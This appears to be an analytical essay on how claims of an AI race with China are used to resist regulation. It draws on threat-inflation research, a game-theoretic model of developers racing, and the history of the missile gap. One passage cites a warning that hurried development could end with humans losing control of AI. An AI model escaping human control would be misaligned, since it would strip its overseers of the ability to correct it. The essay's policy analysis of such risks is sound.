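# Race framings as lobbying instruments in technology policy

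## What a race framing is and how to judge one

A race framing presents a policy question as part of a contest with a foreign rival that one side will win. Companies, armed services and officials in the United States have used race framings for about seventy years, in debates over missiles, computers, phone networks and now artificial intelligence. They often add a request that the government drop, delay or refuse some limit on their own work.

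On 21 May 2026 President Donald Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. The order would have let companies volunteer their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). Trump told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). This may not have been the whole reason, since some of Nextgov's anonymous sources said that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony (*White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026). Twelve days later Trump signed an order that asks companies for up to 30 days instead of 90 (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive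 order drastically shifts the administration's stance*).

### The terms

Most race framings rest on a gap claim, which is a statement that a rival is ahead, or soon will be, on some measure of capability. Trump's version was milder than most, because he said that the United States was ahead and that the order might cause it to lose that lead.

Gap claims are about relative capability, meaning what one side can do compared with the other on a given measure at a given date. A claim that leaves out the measure or the date is hard to check. Someone who says that China is winning in AI could mean published papers, the best model's test scores, chips, electricity supply or the number of factories using AI, and a country can be ahead on one of these and well behind on another.

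A lead is the time, in months or years, that the follower needs to match what the leader can do now. People confuse it with relative capability. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Nobody can convert that two percent into months without knowing how long the follower takes to improve by that much.

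A quoted lead is partly a measurement and partly a forecast. If the leader reaches some level of performance in January and the follower reaches it in July, the lead in January was six months, but nobody could know this until July. Analysts therefore usually estimate today's lead by measuring how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, and they assume that the follower will take the same time to reach the leader's current level.

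Oversight here means any outside limit or check on a developer, such as regulation, antitrust action, testing, liability, or an arms-control treaty. Lobbying means any organized attempt to influence what legislators or officials decide. Much of it is public. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists newspaper ads, industry white papers and congressional hearings among the places where technology companies promote the idea of a race with China. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) reports that industry witnesses often appealed to competition and hostility between countries in the US Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024. Armed services lobby too, and governments adopt the framing as their own. The White House website for *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance"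 in AI.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, object to the word "race" because they see no finish line in AI. The space race had one, a flag on the Moon, but in AI each side keeps adding capabilities and knowledge leaks from the leader to the follower. They still think that being ahead matters "on the margin". The lack of a finish line makes race claims hard to judge, because a speaker can say at any date that the race is still on and that the decisive stretch is just ahead, and no event will ever count against the claim.

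### What people use race framings for

Speakers put race framings to three uses, sometimes all in one document.

One purpose of a race framing is to obtain money or other public support. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this as a sign of how far the idea of a race had taken hold.

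Speakers also use race framings to persuade the government to scrap a rule, postpone it, or never write it. Sometimes they ask for preemption, a national law that blocks states or cities from making their own rules on a subject. Sometimes they ask for treatment as a national champion, a company that its country regards as an asset and therefore shields from rules or competition. The AI Now Institute, an advocacy group that favors stronger regulation of large technology companies, found that race framings were used against both antitrust and privacy bills. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that outrunning the adversary decides everything, so a state should minimize any constraint that might slow its own developers. He adds that the pattern is older than AI.

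The last use of a race framing is to obtain rules that bind a foreign rival or a commercial competitor, such as export controls on advanced chips. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China, note reports that the Biden administration built its chip controls partly to secure an American lead in AGI. They also note that AI companies invoke the same race when they ask for new energy infrastructure, an end to state regulation and access to copyrighted data. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, asking in August 2026 for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

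Most of the cases in the following sections use a race framing to resist rules, which is the use that requires the most support. Someone who wants money can argue simply that the country is behind and should therefore spend. Someone who wants a rule removed must also claim that the rule would put the rival ahead. Predicting that the rival will lead is separate from predicting that oversight will be the cause. The rival might take the lead for reasons unrelated to rules, and a rule might slow a company down by some weeks without changing which country is ahead.

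### Why the claims are hard to check in time

When a gap claim concerns a foreign military, the evidence is usually secret, and the government that holds it also decides what to release. The best-documented example is from outside technology policy. *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004) examines how the George W. Bush administration argued for war with Iraq. Shortly before Congress voted in October 2002 on authorizing force, the administration released part of an intelligence estimate on Iraqi weapons but withheld forty caveats and dissents. In one of them, the State Department's intelligence bureau concluded that the aluminum tubes cited as central evidence of a nuclear program had no nuclear purpose. The government declassified the dissents in July 2003, four months after the invasion.

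Companies that ask for relief from a rule know more than the officials who decide whether to grant it. A developer knows what its unreleased models can do and roughly how many weeks a testing rule would delay it, while a senator knows neither. The problem is worse with AI than with older technologies because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, AI can't be counted as easily as planes and missiles, and existing assessments of it are imprecise and often off target. A satellite photograph can show how many missiles stand in a field, but not which country has the better AI model.

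A race framing also makes falling behind look far worse than going without a safety rule. Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it. They also quote Vice President JD Vance's worry that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." If falling behind really were a hundred times worse than doing without some safety rule, a one percent chance that the rule would cause it would be enough to cancel out the rule's benefit, and hardly anyone can tell a one percent chance from none. Listeners end up deciding based on how bad it would be to fall behind, and barely consider the evidence for the claimed gap between the rivals.

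This arithmetic works only if there is a catastrophe on just one side. Rendall and colleagues think there is one on the other side, since hurried development could end with humans losing control of AI altogether. Even someone who doesn't share that fear can see that if both sides carry enormous losses, the stakes alone no longer settle the question and the probabilities matter again.

Kaufmann also notes that politicians, mainstream media and most public intellectuals cannot risk looking soft on national security, so few people are willing to argue that a foreign opponent is less dangerous than the government claims.

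### Threat inflation

Political scientists use the term "threat inflation" for describing a danger as greater than the available evidence supports, whether sincerely or not. *War in Iraq* (Freedman 2004) describes a "long tradition of overstatement" in efforts to prepare the public for sacrifice. *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg 2025) traces a bipartisan American habit of persuading through fear, with China as one of two examples.

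Threats are always somewhat ambiguous, and a prudent official will lean toward the darker reading. Kaufmann proposes four signs that a warning has gone past prudence, any one of which is enough:

1. The claim lies beyond what disinterested experts would credit as plausible.
2. The speaker picks the worst case again and again, on questions of fact that have little to do with each other.
3. The speaker holds reassuring evidence to a stricter standard than alarming evidence.
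4. The reasoning is circular. Bush officials treated Iraq's hostile intentions as evidence that it had the weapons, and the weapons as evidence of its intentions.

By his account, the Iraq claims showed all four signs. The last three are more useful for technology policy because an outsider can check for them at the time, using only the speaker's own statements. Checking for the first requires disinterested experts, and many of the best-informed people in AI work for the companies concerned.

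Kaufmann also explains how threat inflation succeeds. Before 2002 the American debate on Iraq was about whether containment could keep Saddam Hussein from attacking his neighbors, and most experts thought it could. Instead of trying to win that debate, the administration raised a different question, whether he might attack Americans directly, and people who had agreed about containment split over it. The technique can work even on people who recognize it, because once they accept that the new question matters more, they have to answer it honestly. A race framing works the same way. Debate over a proposed testing rule begins by weighing safety against cost, and then someone makes it about beating China, which many of the rule's supporters also feel strongly about. False beliefs can be slow to correct. In polls from early 2004, a year after the invasion, 57 percent of Americans still believed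 that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction.

All of this comes from one war, and Kaufmann acknowledges that a single case cannot show whether such failures are common or rare. In *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann 2005), Ronald Krebs offered a competing explanation of the same debate. War also differs from regulation, and the danger in a race framing is often only falling behind.

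Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, sort explanations of threat inflation into four families. Realists, who start from the insecurity of states, say that leaders plan for the worst because they cannot know a rival's intentions, so what later looks like inflation was reasonable caution at the time. Psychological explanations focus on errors of reasoning, such as seeing a rival's arms purchases as proof of aggression and one's own as a response to circumstances. Constructivists focus on national identity and the stories a society tells about itself. Domestic political explanations focus on who gains. A chapter on threat inflation from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that expansive foreign policies benefit a few groups, which then promote the threats that justify those policies, while the costs are spread so thinly that nobody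 organizes against them.

These explanations lead to different remedies, but they look alike from outside. A company that sincerely overrates its rival will publish the same white paper as one that does so on purpose. Thrall and Cramer describe a middle case, which psychologists call motivated bias, in which people come to believe sincerely in whatever suits them because they want to protect their egos and justify earlier decisions. Rendall and colleagues, who apply the idea of threat inflation to the AI race, do not settle the question either. They write that some promoters of the race story probably believe it and that others may be inflating the threat deliberately. Even the first of Kaufmann's signs can fail here, since, according to the realists in Thrall and Cramer's survey, it is mostly impossible to know at the time what is beyond plausible.

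Legislators can usually leave the question of sincerity for later, because they need to know whether the claim is true. A speaker's interest in a claim is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it does not make the claim false. Abiri writes that the Regulation Sacrifice persists because it serves powerful interests. That may explain why people repeat it, but it cannot show that they are wrong. People with something to gain often have the best information. Critics of race framings have commitments too. The AI Now Institute, for example, campaigns for the regulation that it accuses the industry of resisting.

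### Scoring a gap claim

Gap claims are forecasts, or contain one, and a forecast can be scored without reading anybody's mind. Six questions are enough.

1. Who made the claim, and what did they ask for?
2. On what measure was the rival ahead, or going to be?
3. By what date?
4. What happened?
5. In which direction did the claim err, toward overrating the rival or underrating it?
6. Did anyone act on the warning, and did that action change the result?

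Many claims fail at the second or third question, which means they can't be scored as right or wrong. For claims that can be scored, the record should show the direction of each error, because unbiased mistakes should fall on both sides, some too high and some too low. If a source repeatedly errs in the direction that suits its request, its estimates are biased, though ordinary caution could explain this as easily as self-interest. The record also has to include warnings that came true and dangers that nobody warned about, because false alarms make good stories but a collection of only those would prove nothing.

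The sixth question is the hardest, because a warning can prevent what it predicts. Suppose an air force says that the rival will be ahead in five years, the government doubles its spending, and five years later the rival is behind. The forecast was wrong, but it may have been sound when the air force made it. A warning can also cause what it predicts. Arbel and Tokson argue that each country's investment looks aggressive to the other and draws a response, which is then taken as proof that the race was real all along. Rendall and colleagues likewise think China is not obviously racing toward superintelligence now but may feel compelled to if the race framing becomes widely accepted.

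Neither effect applies to a claim about the present. If someone says the rival is ahead today, later evidence about today will settle it, whatever anyone did in between. The effects also matter little for forecasts of the rival's own output, at least over a few years. The missile gap, a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that American politicians warned of between 1957 and 1961, is a good test because building more American missiles could not make Soviet ones disappear. For other forecasts, it helps to check when the response took effect. A program that delivered nothing until after the forecast date cannot have prevented the predicted outcome. If the response was large and came early, there may be no way to tell what would have happened without it, and then the forecast counts neither for nor against the person who made it.

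## The argument from foreign rivalry to lighter rules, step by step

People who cite a foreign rival as a reason to drop a rule rely on five premises, though they rarely state all of them:

1. The rival is close behind us or already ahead.
2. The lead matters for our security or prosperity.
3. The proposed rule slows us down.
4. The rule does not slow the rival equally.
5. The harm from a smaller lead exceeds the harm that the rule prevents.

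If all five hold, the government should drop, delay or refuse the rule. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 newsletter post, uses only two variables: whether regulation is worth its effect on innovation, and whether the American lead is large enough to survive that effect. The longer list helps because two people can agree on both and still disagree about whether the rule would also slow the rival.

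The conclusion is less secure than it looks when each step is judged separately. If the five premises were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be about 33 percent. In practice they aren't independent, and good evidence for one premise is sometimes evidence against another.

### The rival is close or ahead

In AI, the best support for this premise is how quickly Chinese developers caught up with far fewer resources. Abiri cites Stanford University's AI Index, which reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. On a set of mathematics problems, it fell from 24.3 points to 1.6. Meanwhile, the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity, and in 2024 it attracted $109 billion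 in private AI investment, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

The main objection is that test scores can make a rival look closer than it is, because a test can't show much of a gap when both countries' models get nearly everything right. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander compares computing power instead. He estimates that America has a tenfold advantage and converts that into a lead of one to two years.

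A race framing can start from either a large or a small estimate of the lead. The AI developer Anthropic describes the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial, and concludes that their main task is to avoid squandering it. But the argument for lighter rules requires a lead small enough that the delay caused by a rule could erase it. If the lead is two years, a single three-month delay doesn't change who is ahead.

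### The lead matters

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, makes a very strong version of the argument. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to bring a decisive military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", which authoritarian states could use for world conquest. An older, milder version, which Abiri traces to the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, holds that a large lead keeps the peace because a clearly stronger country need not fight to get what it wants.

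In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander argues that if AI is a normal technology, it may resemble electricity, which made Thomas Edison rich but didn't change the balance of power, and which all developed countries now have. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is, how long it lasts, and how a slightly better model leads to military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics also matter. He still accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

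Much of this disagreement is about whether there will be an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to Alexander, separates the two cases. If AI stays ordinary, the loser ends up roughly where Europe is, which the blog's author considers "not that bad", but if AI becomes something like a god, "losing is forever". The second claim may be too quick, because, as a commenter under the post pointed out, a rival a few months behind would soon have an explosion of its own, and would win if its systems improved faster. To prevent this, the leader would have to use those months to shut others out, for instance by buying up the chips.

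### The rule slows us down

Rules differ in how much they slow developers, and the two sides tend to have different rules in mind. Alexander looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill, which mostly require large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for dangerous capabilities. He estimated that the testing would cost $25 million, compared with $25 billion or more to train a next-generation model. People at AI companies told him that the full cost, including complexity and delay, was closer to one percent of training costs, and he adds another one percent for the next round of rules. These costs would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold. If a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years, and each doubling adds the same amount of time, the lead would shrink by three to six days.

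The Strange Loop Canon reply makes the best case for the premise. It argues that compliance work slows a whole company because it can't be kept apart from everything else the company does. Facebook's roughly 2,000 legal staff are 2.5 percent of its employees, but the reply argues that they strain the business by far more than that. It also predicts that rules will ratchet upward, as financial rules did after 2008. The reply doesn't measure the strain, but it is right that direct cost is a poor guide to delay. A rule that kept a finished model off the market for 90 days would add almost nothing to the cost of training it but would still set the company back three months.

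Alexander agrees that some rules are a serious burden. His example is the Colorado AI Act of 2024, which requires institutions that use AI to make decisions to carry out yearly assessments for discrimination. Its costs fall on schools, hospitals and small businesses, and he thinks putting AI to use is where China is most likely to win.

### The rule does not slow the rival equally

This premise looks almost trivially true, because an American statute doesn't bind a laboratory in Hangzhou. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American labs and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead in AI. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in an interview quoted by Navigating AI Risks, "Trust me, China is not busy stopping things because of regulation." David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, complained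 in January 2025 that Biden's executive order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

Regulation does delay AI releases in China, though. Abiri notes that the country has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, which require security assessments before release, and that regulators held back Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot for roughly six months. But Beijing dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the final rules, and he reports that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks.

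A rule can also slow a rival that it doesn't bind. If the rival learns by copying what the leader releases, a rule that delays those releases also delays the rival.

### The harm from a smaller lead exceeds the harm that the rule prevents

One argument for this premise is how bad it would be if an authoritarian state got there first. A subtler one is that a lead gives a country time to be careful. Aschenbrenner argues that the risks are greatest in a tight race, because each side abandons caution for fear of the other, so every month of lead matters for safety too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed in an interview with ChinaTalk that legislation could let China jump ahead, and suggested using six months of a two-year lead for safety. This argument supports protecting the lead, but it can't support refusing every rule, because a lead improves safety only if the country uses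 some of it for caution.

Amodei has since moved further, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower improvement of AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, but he also proposes legislation with mandatory testing and speed limits. Such a law would bind both his own company, one of the leading developers, and its competitors.

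The main objection is that the premise compares the rule with a smaller lead and leaves out the dangers of racing. Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one side can win, and it might not be the United States. They also argue that a race could make war more likely, because a country that fears for its nuclear deterrent may be quick to strike in a crisis. Alexander adds that governments overreact to catastrophes, as they did with aviation after the attacks of September 11, so a small rule now may prevent a much heavier one later.

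Even someone who accepts all five premises should ask whether dropping the rule is the best way to protect the lead. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Alexander cites a projection that selling advanced chips to China would cut the American advantage in computing power from between tenfold and thirtyfold to about twofold. A drop from tenfold to twofold would shorten the lead by eight to seventeen months, using the same conversion that gave three to six days for safety rules. He notes that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including Sacks, favor selling the chips.

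### Abiri's three assumptions

Abiri argues that the Regulation Sacrifice can achieve its aim only if three assumptions hold. The durable lead assumption is that a short period of fast, unregulated development produces a lead that rivals cannot quickly close. The low drag assumption is that oversight takes enough time or money to affect the race. The net strategic benefit assumption is that arriving first adds more security than hasty, lightly governed deployment removes. He thinks the evidence is against all three.

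Abiri's evidence on durability is the strongest. Besides the shrinking test gaps, he cites falling costs, open publication, leaks and researchers who change jobs. The price of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in two years, but the implications are less clear. If leads last only months, a country gains little by racing, because the rival will soon have the same abilities. But a three-month delay also uses up much more of an eight-month lead than of a five-year one. Which consideration matters more depends on whether there is a moment when being ahead decides something lasting, because only then could losing a few months do great harm. Abiri partly concedes this when he writes that the sacrifice "might prove rational" if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits.

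Abiri's evidence on drag mostly compares good rules with bad ones, but the argument is about rules versus no rules. He cites the US Food and Drug Administration, whose median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. That is a large improvement, but it still leaves about ten months of review. A British program for testing financial products cut approval times by 40 percent, but only compared with the regulator's usual procedure. IBM's faster data clearance came from its own governance program. Abiri introduces one survey as early data from AI-specific regulation, but it asked investors about digital assets. He also grants that the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US banking law, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. This is good evidence that the design of a rule matters, but it gives only weak support to the claim that rules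 have no cost. Studies that measure the cost of regulation directly are a better test.

Rapid diffusion is also a problem for Abiri's third conclusion. He warns that without oversight, AI will help people spread disinformation and build biological weapons. But if foreign models can match American ones within months, a rule that binds only American developers may delay these dangers by only that long. The case for regulating the models themselves therefore also depends on what the rival does. Some measures avoid this problem, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which works whichever country's model the customer used.

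### How much lead a rule uses up

An invented example shows how much turns on details that speakers usually leave out. Suppose that the leading country starts L months ahead, that a rule delays each of its new models by d months, and that the rival suffers a share s of the same delay. After n releases:

Lead = L − n × d × (1 − s)

Let the starting lead be 8 months and the delay 3 months, and count four releases. None of these numbers is an estimate.

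| Share of the delay that the rival also suffers | Lead if the delays accumulate | Lead if there is only one delay |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | −4 months | 5 months |
| s = 0.5 | 2 months | 6.5 months |
| s = 1 | 8 months | 8 months |

The same rule therefore leaves the country anywhere from four months behind to eight months ahead. If delays accumulate, the two countries are level after four releases when the rival is delayed a third as long. With a shorter delay of one month per release, the leader would still be four months ahead even if the rival had no delay. The two versions of Trump's 2026 order, with up to 90 and up to 30 days of testing, differ by about this much if companies treat the whole period as a delay.

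Whether delays accumulate depends on how developers work. If a company trains its next model while the government tests the current one, every release comes three months late and the lead drops once, from eight months to five. Delays accumulate if the company cannot start on the next model until it has released the last one, perhaps because it needs the revenue or the staff, or if the rule limits development itself, as Amodei's proposed speed limits would. He pairs these limits with export controls and with coordination with China, which would protect the starting lead and raise s.

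The value of s depends partly on how the rival catches up. Alexander describes China's strategy as following fast, and says that most advances by one country soon spread to the other or get stolen. A rival that copies released products has to wait for them, so s is high, but a rival that steals unreleased models or finds its own shortcuts doesn't have to wait. Abiri's example of DeepSeek, which matched an American model using less powerful chips, looks at least partly like a shortcut.

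Regulation in the rival country also raises s, but its effect is easy to count twice. If the lead held steady at eight months while Chinese regulators were vetting models, the delays they caused helped keep it steady and are already reflected in that figure. Only further Chinese delays would offset a new American rule.

The formula also assumes that the rule only causes delay, which Alexander doubts. SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and tracking chips would make smuggling them harder. If such measures work, they lengthen the American lead.

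### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

In the worked example, a law sets the delay. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models what developers choose when no law binds them.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, and then picks a safety level between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning total safety. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning team's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

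Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Take the simplest case, in which nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All the teams then pick the same safety level, and with n teams each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety level by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth the safety level times e. The price is a slightly higher risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain and the price balance when:

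Safety level = μ ÷ (e × n)

If the calculated safety level is above 1, the teams choose total safety. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the level is 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Increasing the number of teams to five raises the risk to 80 percent. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers it to zero. A higher μ also lowers the risk, because cutting back on safety then helps a team little compared with skill.

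Information usually increases the risk. In the two-team example, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent whether the teams learn only their own capabilities or everybody's. When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its margin over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a bigger margin therefore takes more care, as Aschenbrenner argues. This also suggests that a race framing might reduce safety even if it is false, because the leading developer in this model takes fewer precautions if it is persuaded that its margin is thin and that a rival's victory would be terrible.

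Armstrong and colleagues list several omissions from their model, including uncertain information, levels of enmity that differ between teams, and a race that unfolds over time. The model also assumes that teams cannot copy each other and that precautions always slow development. Alexander and Abiri dispute the second assumption. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader suggested adding a government regulator, and another noted that developers may need some safety to make a working product.

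In the two-team example with no information, if a regulator holds both teams to total safety, the more capable team still wins, there is no disaster, and each team's expected payoff doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. If the law binds only one team, the free team no longer faces an opponent who cuts corners, so its best safety level rises from 0.5 to about 0.82. The free team wins two times out of three, but the risk of disaster falls from 50 percent to about 12 percent, and even the regulated team does better than it would without the law, with an expected payoff of 0.33. This result assumes that both teams consider a disaster at least as bad as the other's victory. Armstrong and colleagues exclude teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, and such a team could be worse off as the only one under the law than with no law at all.

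## How the missile gap was estimated, used and disproved

In February 1960 American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 launchers for nuclear-armed intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by mid-1961, but it had only four by then. The once-secret estimates and the true numbers are now public, so anyone can trace where the error came from and who used it.

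The agencies had already made a similar mistake with bombers. In July 1955 American military attachés counted 28 Bison long-range bombers flying over an air show in Moscow. The US Air Force assumed about twice as many existed, and in 1956 the agencies forecast that the Soviets could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States within four or five years. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* reprints the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of how economists at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) caught the error. The economists studied the serial numbers on the tails of photographed planes and found some ending in 10 to 14 and in 20 to 24, but none ending in 15 to 19, so the factory was building Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. The Soviets may also have flown the same planes past the attachés more than once. By 1960 the agencies put the entire Soviet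 heavy bomber force at 135.

### From test flights to forecasts

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM, and in October it used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. US intelligence agencies responded in December with a special National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment that the CIA has released as *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). They estimated that the Soviets would probably have up to ten ICBMs ready for use sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959, could have 100 about a year later, and could have 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. The 500 would therefore be ready sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1962, dates that also appear in the CIA's briefing notes, *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*.

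Kaplan argues that the figure of 500 missiles came from the failed bomber forecast, and that Air Force analysts changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number. The agencies wrote that they had "arbitrarily" defined a substantial force as 500 missiles, which is consistent with his account but doesn't prove it.

Howard Stoertz, a CIA analyst who had worked on the estimates, reviewed them in 1968 and blamed the overestimates mainly on inadequate evidence. His summary is preserved in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). American radar and listening posts picked up nearly all successful Soviet test flights, so the agencies knew a good deal about the missile's range and power. They could see very little of the factories that might be building it or the places where the army might be installing it. The U-2 spy plane had flown over the Soviet Union since 1956 but had photographed only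 narrow strips of the country. The analysts decided that their failure to find launch sites did not mean there were none.

The agencies could reasonably discount their failure to find launch sites, because nobody had searched most of the places where the missiles could be. A shortage of test flights was harder to discount, because the agencies expected to detect them. In November 1958, a panel of missile experts that advised the CIA expected 20 to 30 more ICBM tests by the following July. When the panel met again in August 1959, the Soviets had carried out only 15. The panel concluded that the program was moving at a deliberate pace and was not a crash effort, but it still thought the Soviets might have 400 to 500 missiles in service by late 1962.

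In 1960 Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile research with Edward Proctor, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would require hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps as many as 500,000, and numerous factories. A program of that size should have been detectable in many ways besides photographs, and the two men were baffled to find no sign of it.

The agencies kept giving numbers because defense planners needed them. In a February 1961 note that survives with Stoertz's review, Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to pass over it, but he wrote that the ICBM was too serious a threat for the agencies to refuse to talk in numbers.

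The agencies could not count Soviet missiles, so they tried to work out how many the Soviets would want. Their February 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, shows the method. They calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 would give the Soviets a very high assurance of severely damaging American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. They thought this would take a crash program, saw no sign of one, and estimated 140 to 200 instead. Six months later, in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, they conceded that such calculations depended too heavily on assumptions to be a reliable guide to Soviet goals.

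| Date of estimate | Main forecast for mid-1961 | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 missiles, at some point between mid-1960 and mid-1962 | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers | 185 | About 140 |
| August 1960 | 150 (CIA) | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | No separate figure |
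| Later count | 4 | | |

The August 1960 figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the June 1961 figures from the agency history in Bird and Bird. By September 1961 the agencies were judging what was already there instead of forecasting for mid-1961.

Better evidence made the same agencies' forecasts much more accurate. In February 1960 they predicted that the Soviets would have 350 to 450 launchers in mid-1963. In September 1961 they predicted 75 to 125, and the actual number was 91.

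### The dissenting services

From 1960 the armed services gave differing estimates of the Soviet missile force, and each service's estimate suited its budget. A large Soviet force would justify more American bombers and missiles, most of which would go to the Air Force. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money and would get more if the Soviet force was small. In August 1960 the Air Force forecast 700 Soviet launchers for mid-1963, the CIA 400, and the Army and Navy 200.

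Stoertz, who knew some of the Air Force officers well, did not think they were cheating. In an interview for WGBH's public television series *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, he described them as professionally convinced that a great power would naturally build a large intercontinental force as soon as it could. When Soviet testing paused, they took it as a sign that the Soviets were getting ready to deploy the missile, while CIA analysts took it as a sign of a slower program. He thought the Air Force held on to its first estimate too long, which is close to motivated bias, but also that it is hard to know what negative evidence means.

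The Air Force defended its high estimate with claims that no photograph could disprove, a flaw that outsiders could have spotted without knowing anyone's motives. Its intelligence chief inferred a large missile force from his belief that Moscow wanted "decisive military superiority". When searches failed to find the missiles, Air Force officers answered that they were in areas nobody had photographed. According to Kaplan, intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, gave briefings on ICBMs hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. In 1960 an interagency group obtained the Air Force's list of suspected sites. The group appears to have examined about 95 locations, and the only one it could confirm was the known test range.

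The Army's intelligence chief objected to this way of handling evidence in a footnote to the August 1960 estimate. He wrote that much of the direct evidence was negative and that rejecting it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". He was right, and his argument would have been sound whichever service had made it. But the low forecasts did not all come from better reasoning. Anyone who habitually guessed low would have come close, because the true number was tiny. Kaplan reports that the head of naval intelligence had for years refused to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb, because he doubted that any other country could do what he and his wartime colleagues had done.

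Budget interests explain why the Air Force forecast more Soviet missiles than the Army and Navy did better than they explain why all the forecasts were so far off. The Air Force's August 1960 figure for mid-1961 was 50 times too high, and the Army and Navy's was more than 12 times too high. In 1957, when the overestimate was at its worst, the services did not seriously disagree about the numbers. The CIA also overestimated, although it had no missiles to buy. All of them believed that the Soviets wanted to threaten the American homeland and would put everything they could into doing so.

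British analysts estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately than American analysts did, although they worked from very similar and perhaps identical raw intelligence. Much of the American error must therefore have come from assumptions rather than evidence. But British estimates of Soviet medium- and intermediate-range missiles were relatively poor for most of the period, and in 1961 new intelligence strongly supported the American figure for medium-range missiles.

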